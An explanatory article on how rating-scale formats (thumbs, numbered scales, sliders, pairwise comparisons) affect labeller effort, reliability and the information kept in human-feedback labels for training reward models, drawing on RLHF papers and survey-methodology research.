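# How rating-scale format affects labellers' effort and label quality in human feedback for AI training

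## What are labellers asked to do, and how is a label judged good?

In AI training, human feedback means people's judgements of what a model produces. Companies that build chat assistants pay people to read the text a model writes for users and judge how good it is, then use those judgements to train the model further. A person who does this work is a labeller (research papers also use annotator, rater or crowdworker). The text or behaviour the labeller judges is a response, and the judgement, as the project stores it, is a label.

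The format of a label is the set of choices on the labeller's screen, which may be thumbs up or thumbs down, a row of numbered buttons, a slider, or two responses side by side. Survey researchers have studied such formats for decades, mostly in questionnaires that ask people about their own opinions or moods. Their findings apply only partly to labelling, because a labeller may have to read several hundred words on a subject she doesn't know well before she can judge them.

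### One prompt, six formats

Suppose a user asks a chat assistant why bread goes stale and how to keep it fresh. The model writes two responses, which go to a labeller who bakes. Response A explains in three sentences that starch in the crumb slowly crystallises, and recommends keeping the loaf in a bag at room temperature or freezing it. Response B fills half a page under neat headings and gives the same cause, but recommends the refrigerator, where bread goes stale faster.

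Suppose a labeller thinks response A is better than response B, though B is mostly right. If she can only give each one a thumbs up or a thumbs down, she gives A a thumbs up and may well do the same for B. The two labels are then identical and don't show that she preferred A. A 5-point rating lets her record the difference, say with 4 for A and 3 for B, and a slider from 0 to 100 lets her record it more finely, say with 78 and 61. All three labels are ratings, meaning that each applies to a single response, and the research literature calls them cardinal feedback. The number of possible answers (2, 5 or 101) is the number of scale points.

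In a comparison, also called pairwise or ordinal feedback, the labeller sees two responses side by side and picks the better one. The project stores only that choice, so the label would be the same whether both responses were excellent or both were dreadful. In a graded comparison, the labeller also marks how much better the chosen response is. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a dataset from Nvidia, used a scale from −3 to 3, on which "Response 1 is slightly better" becomes −1.

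Ranking two responses is the same as comparing them. Ranking more gives more comparisons, because an order of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs are less useful than the same number of separate comparisons. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. Training on all of a prompt's pairs together prevented this.

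Some projects ask labellers only to pick the best response in a group. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) compares two conversation datasets. In PRISM, people scored every response from 1 to 100, so a researcher can order all of them and estimate the gaps between them. In Community Alignment, people picked one favourite out of four, which shows the preferred response in three of the six possible pairs but leaves the order of the other three responses unknown.

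### From labels to a trained model

Labels usually affect the language model only indirectly. In the InstructGPT procedure, people first write example responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the developers train the language model to imitate them. The developers then collect rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts and use them to train a second model, the reward model, to predict how labellers would judge a response to a given prompt. Finally, the language model generates responses to about 31,000 further prompts that have no labels, the reward model scores each response, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

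The scores are trustworthy only for text of roughly the kind the reward model has seen. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

reward = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π and π₀ are the probabilities that the current and starting models assign to that response, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

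To turn comparisons into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. If the reward model gives A the score r_A and B the score r_B, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers A is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 1.0, the difference is 1, and the formula gives a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%, that the labeller chooses A. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice she made. If she chose A, the loss is 0.31. If she chose B, it is 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the scores and then moves B's above A's. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used the formula to train game-playing and simulated robot agents in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They likened it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where a gap in points predicts how often the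 stronger player wins. They also assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when one option is plainly better, and this lowers the 73% to 71%.

The formula predicts people's choices fairly well. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2022 Anthropic paper by Bai, Jones and colleagues, compared the predicted probabilities with labellers' choices. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident.

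The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so a reward model trained on comparisons has no fixed zero, and its scores for responses to different prompts may not be comparable.

Ratings allow a more direct method, in which developers train the model to predict the rating itself by minimising the squared error, (prediction − rating)². If the baker rated A 4 and B 3 and the model predicts 3.4 and 3.2, the errors are 0.36 and 0.04. The model has the order right, but training still pushes A's score up. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a reward model this way to predict five ratings: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They argue that ratings give the model more to learn from than a choice alone, because a model that predicts verbosity separately is less likely to mistake length for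 quality. The drawback is that ratings also reflect how strict each labeller is. A stricter labeller could prefer A to B, as the baker does, but rate them 3 and 2.

### What well-known projects collected

*Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons that Meta collected for its chat models. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and other universities recruited participants to compare chatbot responses written with and without access to the participants' personal details; 87 participants remain in the final data.

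| Project | What the labeller saw | Label collected | What the reward model learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Two video clips of 1–2 seconds | Left, right, equal or "can't compare" | The choice; "equal" as half a vote each; no "can't compare" pairs |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Two summaries of a Reddit post | 9-point confidence that one is better | The winner only |
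| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 (InstructGPT) | Four to nine responses | A 1–7 rating and yes/no flags for each, then a ranking with ties | Pairs from the ranking |
| Bai and colleagues, 2022 | Two responses in a live chat | A choice with a strength | The choice only, without the weakest preferences |
| *Llama 2*, 2023 | Two responses in a chat | A forced choice with a strength | The choice, with strength as a margin in the loss |
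| Wang and colleagues, 2024 (HelpSteer2) | Two responses, one after the other | Five ratings of each, from 0 to 4 | The ratings, by squared error |
| Wang and colleagues, 2025 (HelpSteer3-Preference) | Two responses | Six steps with no tie, or "neither is valid" | The averaged step, in a scaled Bradley–Terry loss |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 2026 | Two responses | Five steps with a tie in the middle | "Much better" choices only, as plain wins |

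In half of these projects, labellers gave more detailed labels than the reward model used. InstructGPT's labellers rated every response from 1 to 7 before ranking it, but the training loss doesn't include those ratings. Stiennon and colleagues used the 9-point confidence ratings to select cleaner data for choosing between reward models, but trained them only on which response was preferred. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded the most information. Of its 821 usable labels, it dropped 148 ties and 382 mild preferences, which left 291 for the reward model.

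The same thing happens when researchers reuse public data. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each with four labels that state the strength of the preference. *ResponseRank* (2025) studies how to learn from preference strength, but it scores its models against MultiPref's official yes-or-no labels, which come from a majority vote. It also ignores ties, which made up 26% of the labels. Ratings can be converted too. In *Reward Lightning* (2026), five professional labellers rated videos from 1 to 3 for motion, match to the prompt and visual quality, and the project turned the ratings into wins, ties and losses.

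The rating format labellers see on screen and the format of the training data are separate choices. A labeller may spend time deciding between "better" and "slightly better" when that distinction will be dropped before the reward model is trained.

### Effort, reliability and validity

Researchers measure labellers' effort by how long they take, how hard they say the task is, or how many give up. Christiano and colleagues' contractors took 3 to 5 seconds for the average comparison, but their clips lasted only a second or two. The average response in HelpSteer3-Preference has 1,695 characters, close to 300 words. Reading two of those takes more than two minutes at an ordinary pace, not counting the conversation that led up to them or the written reason of 10 to 50 words that the project also required. For text of that length, a format that saves two seconds of clicking saves very little. The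 format can matter more by changing what the labeller thinks about or rereads.

Reliability is the extent to which labels repeat. One of its two forms, retest reliability, is how consistently the same labeller gives the same answer over time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons in total without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. The rate was 74% (34 of 46) where they had first said "much better" and 59% (17 of 29) where they had said "slightly better". Choosing at random among the five options would match the original preference 40% of the time. It is plausible that strong preferences repeat more often than mild ones, but with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

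Agreement between labellers is the other form, and papers report it far more often. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and Stiennon and colleagues found 72%. These percentages are less impressive than they look, because two people guessing on a forced choice between two options would agree half the time.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for agreement that occurs by chance. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the disagreement between the labellers and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two labellers each rate ten responses thumbs up or thumbs down and match on eight. If 14 of their 20 ratings are thumbs up, alpha is 0.55. If 18 are thumbs up, alpha falls just below 0, because two people who approve of nearly everything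 will match on about eight in ten responses by chance. For numerical ratings, alpha can count a disagreement between 0 and 4 as worse than one between 3 and 4.

HelpSteer2 uses a similar measure, weighted Cohen's kappa, which also runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa for helpfulness ratings started at 0.465, rose to 0.706 after clearer guidelines, the removal of unreliable labellers and other checks, and reached 0.791 after a last filter. Part of that rise comes from discarding labels that disagreed. The project collected up to five labels per response, kept the three that agreed most, and finally dropped prompts where the remaining labels still differed widely. In all, it discarded about half of its labels. The 0.89 that Wang and colleagues report for HelpSteer3-Preference was also measured after similar filtering. Neither number shows how consistently people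 use a 5-point rating or a six-step comparison before filtering, so a reader can't use them to rank the two formats.

Measuring agreement also requires several people to judge the same item, and many projects pay for only one label per item. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label so they could cover more material, although they found that the most common answer among three labellers matched the researchers' answer 77% of the time, compared with 72% for a single labeller. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced Community Alignment, is unusual in having at least ten labellers for each of 2,582 prompts. It set out to study differences in what people want. Low agreement may come from these differences as well as from carelessness.

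Validity is how closely labels track the quality they are meant to measure. Labels must be repeatable to do this for long, but even perfectly repeatable labels can track the wrong thing. For example, three labellers who don't know how refrigeration affects bread might all choose response B because it is longer, tidier and more confidently worded. They would agree completely and choose B again next week, but a reward model trained on their labels would learn to favour bad advice that is well presented. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 textbook, warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong response. Bai and colleagues told their labellers that lying isn't helpful, yet the labellers often preferred responses containing broken web links, which they could have detected with a single click.

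Checking the validity of labels requires a standard outside the labels, such as a known correct answer. Most requests to a chat assistant have no known answer, so projects use the researchers' own judgement instead. Bai and colleagues agreed with their labellers only about 63% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues, who trained their labellers closely and kept in touch with them through a shared chat room, agreed with theirs 77% of the time on one set of summaries. The researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time on that set, so their judgement was about as unreliable as the labels they were checking.

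Effort affects both qualities through what survey researchers call satisficing, which means giving an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Jon Krosnick brought the term into survey research in 1991 from the work of the economist Herbert Simon. He expected satisficing when a question is hard, when the person is less able to answer it, and when the person has little reason to try. Krosnick wrote about questionnaires, but labelling long responses quickly for pay seems likely to meet his conditions at least as often, though a project can check its labellers' work in ways that a pollster can't.

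Satisficing looks different in different formats. A tired labeller may give every response a 4, leave the slider near where it started, or keep choosing the response on the left. Some of these habits are easy to detect. For example, the average label in HelpSteer3-Preference is −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so the labellers as a group did not favour one side. A habit of choosing the longer response is much harder to detect, and if many labellers share it, agreement between them rises.

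## How many points should a rating scale have?

Reward Lightning gave its labellers three points to choose from, HelpSteer2 gave five, InstructGPT seven and PRISM a hundred. A scale with more points improves labels only if labellers can see the finer differences it lets them record and would rate them the same way on another day.

*The Optimal Number of Response Alternatives for a Scale* (Cox, 1980) reviewed 80 years of research on this question. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* (Van Bebber, Wigman and colleagues, 2019) summarizes Cox's argument as a balance between signal and noise. More points can carry more signal, because people who differ slightly no longer have to give the same answer. But the extra points add random error when people can't use them properly. The baker who rated response A 4 and response B 3 on a 5-point scale could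 presumably give them different ratings on a 20-point scale too, but whether she gave A 15 or 16 might depend on her mood.

Cox thought the best number of points differs between questions and between people, so he didn't recommend a single number. He advised against two or three points, which carry too little information, and against more than nine, which he thought brought no further benefit. He preferred an odd number wherever a neutral position makes sense, and he considered clear instructions and wording crucial.

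### What rounding costs

A rating scale loses information by rounding each labeller's impression to one of the available answers. To calculate the loss, suppose many labellers judge the same response, and their impressions follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on its true quality, μ, with a standard deviation of 1. Fisher information measures how much one label contributes to an estimate of μ. With n independent labels, the standard error of a good estimate is about 1/√(n × information). An unrounded impression has an information of 1, so the information in a rounded one is also the share kept after rounding.

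Now cut the bell curve into K categories. A category that runs from a to b catches a proportion P of the impressions, and φ is the height of the curve at a given point. The category contributes

[φ(a) − φ(b)]² / P

to the information, and the total is the sum over all K categories. The part in square brackets is the rate at which the category gains or loses impressions when μ moves slightly.

On a thumbs-up/thumbs-down scale with the cut exactly at μ, each category receives half of the impressions. The curve is 0.399 high at the cut, so each category contributes 0.399² / 0.5, or 0.318. The total is 2/π, or about 0.64. *Scattering Measures and Information Geometry* (2026) gives the same fraction for a measurement recorded only as above or below a central threshold.

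With three points, the best cuts lie 0.612 above and below μ. Each outer category contains 27% of the impressions and contributes 0.405, so the total rises to 0.81. The middle category contributes nothing itself, because a small shift in μ moves as many impressions into it as out of it. It still improves the scale, because a labeller with a middle option uses the outer ones only for responses she feels more strongly about.

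For longer scales there is a shortcut. Cabral Farias and Brossier (2013), in *Optimal Scalar Quantization for Parameter Estimation*, give a general formula for the information that a measurement loses when an instrument sorts it into categories. For the mean of a bell curve, their formula reduces to

information kept = 1 − average of (y − m)²

where y is an impression and m is the average impression in its category. The subtracted term is the mean squared rounding error. Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, tabulated the smallest possible values of this error for engineers who were converting analogue signals to digital ones. Subtracting his values from 1 gives the shares below. Statisticians had also studied the problem by then: Hung and Kshirsagar (1984), in *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power*, cite work from 1957 by a different Cox on how much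 information survives when the normal curve is grouped.

| Scale points | Share of information kept | Labels needed to match 100 unrounded ones |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 157 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 123 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 113 |
| 5 | 0.92 | 109 |
| 6 | 0.94 | 106 |
| 7 | 0.96 | 105 |
| 9 | 0.97 | 103 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 102 |

Thumbs up/down ratings need about 50% more labels than a 7-point scale. A 5-point scale needs only 4% more labels than a 7-point scale, and even a scale with unlimited points would need no more than 8% fewer than a 5-point scale. Evenly spaced categories, which are closer to what a row of numbered buttons suggests, do almost as well as optimally spaced ones. By Max's figures, five evenly spaced categories keep at least 91.8% of the information, compared with 92.0% for the optimal spacing.

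These shares assume that impressions follow a bell curve, that labellers judge independently, that each labeller applies the same cuts every time, and that the cuts are in the best places. Those places depend on μ, which the project is trying to find out. If a response is one standard deviation better than the point where labellers switch from thumbs down to thumbs up, a thumb rating keeps only 0.44 of the information. At two standard deviations it keeps 0.13, because nearly everyone approves. A 5-point scale that is off-centre by the same amounts keeps 0.84 and 0.56. Extra points therefore help more than the table suggests when a project can't tell in advance how good the responses will be.

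Rounding by itself never makes a longer scale worse because, as Cabral Farias and Brossier note, adding a cut to an existing set leaves the information unchanged or raises it. The noise in Cox's argument therefore has to come from the person using the scale. If a labeller is slightly less consistent with seven points than with five, the longer scale is still better as long as the variance of her judgements grows by less than 4% (0.956 / 0.920 = 1.04). In a move from two points to five, the variance could grow by 45% before the advantage disappeared.

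### What people do with longer scales

Preston and Colman (2000), in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, tested eleven scale lengths on the same people. They asked 149 volunteers, most of them students at the University of Leicester, to think of a shop or restaurant they had visited and give it an overall score from 0 to 100. The volunteers then rated five aspects of its service, such as promptness and cleanliness, on each of ten scales of 2 to 11 points and on a 101-point scale, for which they wrote down a number. Each person received the scales in a different random order. One to three weeks later, 129 of them filled in the whole questionnaire again.

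The table gives results for most of the scale lengths. Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's, measures how closely answers to several questions on one subject correlate with each other. The validity column shows how well the sum of the five ratings correlated with the overall score. The last three columns show participants' ratings of the scales themselves, from 0 to 100.

| Scale points | Retest reliability | Cronbach's alpha | Validity | Easy to use | Quick to use | Lets me express my feelings |
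|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 79 | 87 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 81 | 87 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 82 | 86 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 84 | 85 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 82 | 84 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 81 | 82 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 83 | 83 | 76 |
| 11 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 77 | 78 | 73 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 74 | 71 | 79 |

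Retest reliability rises with the number of points up to about eight or nine, then falls slightly, as Cox's argument predicts. Preston and Colman recommend seven, nine or ten points and consider the popularity of 5-point scales less justified. However, the 5-point scale did not differ significantly in retest reliability from any longer scale, although the 2-point and 3-point scales were significantly less reliable than scales of six to ten points. None of the differences in alpha or validity were significant. The validity test was undemanding, because the standard was another answer by the same person in the same questionnaire. Everyone also used all eleven scales in one sitting, so people may have remembered an earlier answer and converted it, which would make the scales look more alike than they are.

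Simulations give a smoother version of the same curve. Lozano and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity*, generated answers to 30 questions for samples of 50 to 500 people, varying the number of options from two to nine and how strongly the questions correlated. Reliability and validity rose with every added option, but hardly at all from seven onwards, and the best range was four to seven. *The effect of number of rating scale categories* (Cicchetti and colleagues, 1985) reports a simulation closer to labelling, of agreement between raters who use a clinical scale. Agreement rose steadily up to seven points and didn't increase substantially from there to a hundred. Simulated raters don't get tired or confused by a long scale unless the researcher programs that in, so these studies are better evidence of how much rounding lowers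 reliability than of how many points people can handle.

In experiments with real questionnaires, adding response options improves precision but usually not validity. For *The effect of varying the number of response alternatives in rating scales* (2009), Maydeu-Olivares, Kramp and colleagues had students at the University of Barcelona answer the same questions with two, three and five options in a one-hour session, with other questionnaires in between. One group of 746 answered ten questions about how they approach problems, and another group of 426 answered five about satisfaction with life. More options raised internal consistency (measured by Cronbach's alpha) but did not change how well total scores correlated with related questionnaires. Total scores from the two-option and five-option versions correlated at 0.84 in the larger group and 0.81 in the smaller one. Correcting for measurement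 error raised these correlations to between 0.91 and 0.95, so the two formats were measuring nearly the same thing.

Leonard Simms and colleagues randomly assigned 1,358 undergraduates to groups for *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019). According to *Strongly agree* (2019), a University at Buffalo press release about the study, five groups answered a 44-item personality questionnaire twice, on scales that differed by one point (two and three points for the first group). A sixth group answered it twice on a continuous line. Precision was lower with two to five options than with six or more, and neither going beyond six options nor using the line improved it. Validity, measured by correlations with outside criteria, did not follow that pattern.

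The validity results are probably flat because the expected improvement is too small to detect, so they don't show that the extra precision is worthless. In Preston and Colman's data, alpha rose from 0.79 with three points to 0.85 with seven. That would raise a correlation of 0.40 with an outside measure to about 0.41, by the standard formula for how unreliability weakens correlations. Splitting 1,358 students into six groups leaves a little over 200 in each, and a correlation from a group of that size is uncertain by about 0.06 either way.

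Simms also argues for an even number of points, whereas Cox prefers an odd number. In the press release, Simms says that people choose the middle when they are unsure, indifferent or in a hurry, and that this adds noise. The disagreement applies less directly to labels. The middle of an agreement scale means "neither", which can be a way of not answering, but on a quality scale it means a mediocre response, and many responses are mediocre. Hurried labellers can still choose the middle to avoid making a judgement, but removing it would force careful labellers to rate mediocre responses as better or worse than they are.

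The clearest figures on effort are in *The Agony of Choice* (Egloff, Müssig and Kubiak, 2021), in which 540 people answered two questionnaires, one on personality and one on managing emotions. Going from two options to eleven added 1.7 seconds per item. People found two options, eleven options and a continuous line less acceptable than the questionnaires' original scales. Validity was the same for all the formats. Preston and Colman's participants also disliked both extremes. They found the two-point scale quick but much too coarse, and the 101-point scale expressive but slow. The 101-point scale may have been slow partly because participants had to write a number instead of circling one.

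### Why Cronbach's alpha flatters longer scales

Cronbach's alpha depends on the correlations between questions, and coarse answers lower those correlations even if people's opinions stay the same. Suppose that people's underlying opinions on any two of ten questions correlate at 0.5. With yes-or-no answers split at the middle of each bell curve, the correlation between the recorded answers is

(2/π) × arcsin(0.5) = 0.33

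For ten questions, alpha is 10r / (1 + 9r), where r is the correlation between any two of them. Alpha is 0.91 for the underlying opinions and 0.83 for the yes-or-no answers. Moving from two options to many would therefore raise alpha towards 0.91, even if respondents thought no harder about the questions.

A variant called ordinal alpha uses the recorded answers to estimate the correlations between the underlying opinions, which removes this effect. When Egloff and colleagues calculated both versions, ordinary alpha was lowest on the two-option scale, but ordinal alpha was not. The loss in ordinary alpha is real for anyone who adds up the raw answers, but it is the same rounding loss described earlier. Researchers who also treat it as evidence that people answer more consistently on longer scales are counting it twice.

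Alpha can also rise because of habits that make the answers worse. Someone who favours the ends of a scale will choose them for question after question, which makes the answers correlate whatever the questions are about. Longer scales leave more room for such habits. Van Bebber and colleagues recount Lee Cronbach's own warning that adding options to raise reliability could encourage extreme answers and reduce validity. Maydeu-Olivares and colleagues found that a statistical model in which all the questions measure one thing fitted less well as the number of options grew. Such habits could explain this, but more detailed answers also make existing flaws in a model easier to detect.

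### When labellers use the same scale differently

Some people favour the ends of a rating scale and others avoid them. Survey researchers call these habits response styles, where "response" means the person's answer, not a model's text. *Psychometric benefits of self-chosen rating scales over given rating scales* (Kutscher and Eid, 2024) cites earlier studies in which 11% to 60% of participants showed a response style. Response styles arise partly because people can't tell what the options mean or how they differ. They are also partly a personal tendency that stays the same across topics and over several years, so even an ideal scale wouldn't remove them entirely.

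A common remedy for such differences between labellers, including differences in strictness, is to standardise each one's scores:

standardised score = (rating − labeller's average) / labeller's standard deviation

Suppose the baker's ratings average 3.5 across all the responses she has judged, and a stricter colleague's average 2.5, both with a standard deviation of 1. The baker gave A a 4 and B a 3, while her colleague gave them a 3 and a 2. Standardising turns both labellers' scores into +0.5 and −0.5, which removes the difference in strictness. A third labeller, who favours the ends of the scale, averages 3 with a standard deviation of 2 and gives A a 5 and B a 1. Standardising shrinks the gap between her scores from 4 to 2, which is still twice the gap between the others' scores.

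Standardising assumes that labellers saw responses of similar quality on average. If one labeller happened to rate most of a poor model's responses, her low average reflects their quality, and standardising would erase a real difference. A project can avoid this by assigning responses at random. It also needs enough ratings from each labeller. With ten ratings, a labeller's average is uncertain by about 0.3 of her standard deviation, and with a hundred, by about 0.1. Standardising cannot recover distinctions that a labeller never recorded. If she uses only 1 and 5 on a 5-point scale, her ratings are no more detailed than a thumbs up or thumbs down.

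Kutscher and Eid tested letting people choose their own rating scale. They recruited 7,042 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that AI projects also use. The workers answered eight questions about their psychological well-being twice, once on a randomly assigned 4-point, 6-point or 11-point scale and once on whichever of the three they chose. The researchers then used a statistical model to group the workers by how they used the options. With self-chosen scales, 55–58% used the whole range as intended, a rise of 12–15% over the assigned scales, and the answers had better psychometric properties overall.

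Even when workers chose their own scale, more than four in ten still used it in some other way. The workers also answered the same eight questions twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. A labelling project that let labellers choose their scale would have to combine ratings from scales of three lengths. Because labellers who choose eleven points may differ from those who choose four, the project would have to standardise each labeller's scores or have several people rate some responses on different scales, rather than simply stretch one scale to fit another.

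### From questionnaires to training labels

Cox built his review around the distinction between subject-centred scales, which measure differences between the people answering, as a personality questionnaire does, and stimulus-centred scales, which measure differences between the things being rated. Labelling projects need the second kind, because they compare AI responses and the labellers should ideally be interchangeable. Nearly all of the experiments above used the first kind. Preston and Colman's participants did judge something outside themselves, but each chose a different shop or restaurant, so the study can't show whether two people would agree about the same one.

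Response styles can also distort comparisons between outputs. A lenient labeller who rates both A and B raises both scores equally, so the difference between them stays the same. But if she rates only A and a strict labeller rates only B, the difference in their leniency will look like a difference in quality. This can happen whenever a project divides single ratings among many labellers, and adding points to the scale does not prevent it.

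Questionnaires also add up several answers, so a short scale harms the total less than it harms each answer. In the ten-question example, using two options cut the reliability of the total from 0.91 to 0.83, a loss of less than a tenth, but it cut the correlation between two single answers from 0.5 to 0.33, a loss of a third. A training label is often a single answer, so a labelling project shouldn't expect two or three options to do nearly as well as five, even when questionnaire studies find that they do.

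A reward model effectively averages labels because it learns from thousands of them on different responses. Errors in individual labels can partly cancel out when labellers rate many similar responses. With a coarse scale, this works only if labellers disagree a little. If every labeller gives both response A and response B a thumbs up, more labels won't show which is better. If 90% approve of A and 70% approve of B, the difference appears in the totals. A short scale is therefore worst at distinguishing between responses that everyone finds clearly good, or between responses that everyone finds clearly bad.

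Having too few points near the top of a scale becomes a practical problem once a model is good enough that most of its responses land there. Van Bebber and colleagues studied something similar in a questionnaire on psychological distress, whose users usually merge the three highest of its five options into one. Using answers from about a thousand patients, they found that merging made measurement less precise for people with medium and high distress, whom the separate options had helped to distinguish. Correlations with other measures fell by less than 0.02, so a researcher who checked only those would have missed the loss of precision. By analogy, a labelling project with mostly good responses would do better to use two or three of its points to distinguish between good responses than to use them for degrees of badness that labellers rarely see.

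If a labeller doesn't know that bread goes stale faster in the refrigerator, a scale with more points lets her record her mistake more precisely but doesn't correct it. Clear wording may matter more than the number of points. Several changes, including clearer guidelines, together sharply raised labeller agreement in HelpSteer2. In the questionnaire studies, lengthening a scale that already had five or more points never produced a comparable rise.

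Egloff and colleagues measured 1.7 extra seconds for nine added options. If each option adds the same time, going from five points to seven adds about 0.4 seconds to each rating. That is 8% of the time for a five-second questionnaire item, but less than 1% of the time it takes to read a 300-word response. Each label would carry 4% more information, according to the rounding calculation. A project that rates long responses could reasonably choose seven points over five, provided its labellers stay almost as consistent. It can check this with a small test in which the same people rate a few hundred responses on both scales and do so again a week later.

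## Is a thumbs up or thumbs down enough?

A thumbs up or thumbs down can be enough when labels cost almost nothing, but a project that pays people to read long responses usually gets more for its money from a finer scale. How much more depends on how good a response must be to get a thumbs up.

### Where the line falls

Take the same bell curve of impressions as in the rounding calculation, and suppose that each labeller gives a thumbs up if her impression is above a fixed line. Let d be the distance from that line up to the response's true quality, φ(d) the height of the curve at the line, and P the proportion of labellers who approve. By the rounding formula, the thumbs up contribute φ(d)²/P to the information and the thumbs down contribute φ(d)²/(1 − P). Together they make

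information kept = φ(d)² / [P(1 − P)]

This gives 0.64 when the line is in the middle of the curve, and 0.0029 / 0.0222, or 0.13, when the response is two standard deviations above the line.

| Distance above the line (standard deviations) | Labellers who approve | Share of information kept | Thumbs needed to match 100 unrounded labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.64 | 157 |
| 1 | 84% | 0.44 | 228 |
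| 1.5 | 93% | 0.27 | 372 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.13 | 763 |
| 3 | 99.9% | 0.015 | about 6,900 |

When nearly everyone approves of a response, the count of thumbs up varies less by chance, which helps. But few labellers are then close enough to the line between thumbs up and thumbs down to change their rating if the response gets slightly better or worse, and this outweighs the benefit. The figures are the same for responses equally far below the line.

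A project whose model already writes mostly acceptable responses is near the bottom of the table. Suppose response A is half a standard deviation better than response B, and the project wants enough labels for the difference to be twice its standard error. If labellers report their unrounded impressions, it needs 32 labels per response. If they give a thumbs up or down, it needs about 50 per response when the line for approval is midway between A and B, and about 175 when the line is so far below both that 98% of labellers approve of A and 93% approve of B.

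The project can make a thumbs up harder to earn by asking a stricter question. Labellers may say yes to "Is this response acceptable?" for almost every response, while "Would you send this to a customer without changing a word?" might split the responses in half, which is when a thumbs up or down gives the most information. However, the question has to become stricter as the model improves, and thumbs from before and after a change no longer mean the same thing. A 5-point scale needs less adjustment because it loses much less information when the ratings are off-centre.

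### What the saved seconds buy

Suppose a labeller takes 60 seconds to read a response and rate it thumbs up or thumbs down. An 11-point scale adds about 1.7 seconds, if the figure Egloff and colleagues measured for questionnaires also applies here. Thumbs therefore save a little under 3% of the time. But even with the best cutoff between up and down, thumbs need 54% more labels to match the precision of the 11-point scale, and 57% more to match a continuous scale.

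In 100 hours, the project can collect 6,000 thumbs or about 5,830 ratings on the 11-point scale. The thumbs carry as much information as 3,800 unrounded labels, and the ratings carry as much as 5,700. If the average response is two standard deviations above the line between thumbs up and thumbs down, the thumbs carry less information than 800 unrounded labels. Ratings on an equally off-centre 5-point scale would carry as much as about 3,300, even if each rating took the full 1.7 extra seconds.

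Thumbs are as efficient as the 11-point scale only when the whole judgement takes about three seconds, because the 11-point scale's extra 1.7 seconds then lengthen the job by as much as the finer scale improves the label. Judging an image or a very short video clip can be that quick, but judging long text takes far longer. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026), a study of chatbot responses, participants took an average of 79 seconds per text trial to rate two responses and choose between them.

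The same study suggests how many labellers a single response needs. In it, 94 people rated responses from 100 PRISM conversations on a slider from 1 to 100, some by reading them and others by listening to a synthetic voice. About nine people rated each response as text, and about nine rated it as audio. The study measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from the labellers. One person's text ratings scored 0.24, which is poor. Averaging the ratings of three to four people gave moderate reliability, and averaging about nine raised the figure to 0.74 for text, just short of the 0.75 conventionally considered good, and to 0.81 for audio.

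These were slider ratings, and thumbs would need more people. The standard formula for the reliability of an average of k labellers is

kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

where r is the reliability of one. With r at 0.241, reaching 0.75 takes ten labellers. If the same people gave thumbs with the line in the middle, r would fall to about (2/π) × arcsin(0.241), or 0.155, and the project would need 17. This matters most when a project wants a dependable verdict on particular responses, for example to check its labellers or compare two models on a small test set. For training, one label for each response may do.

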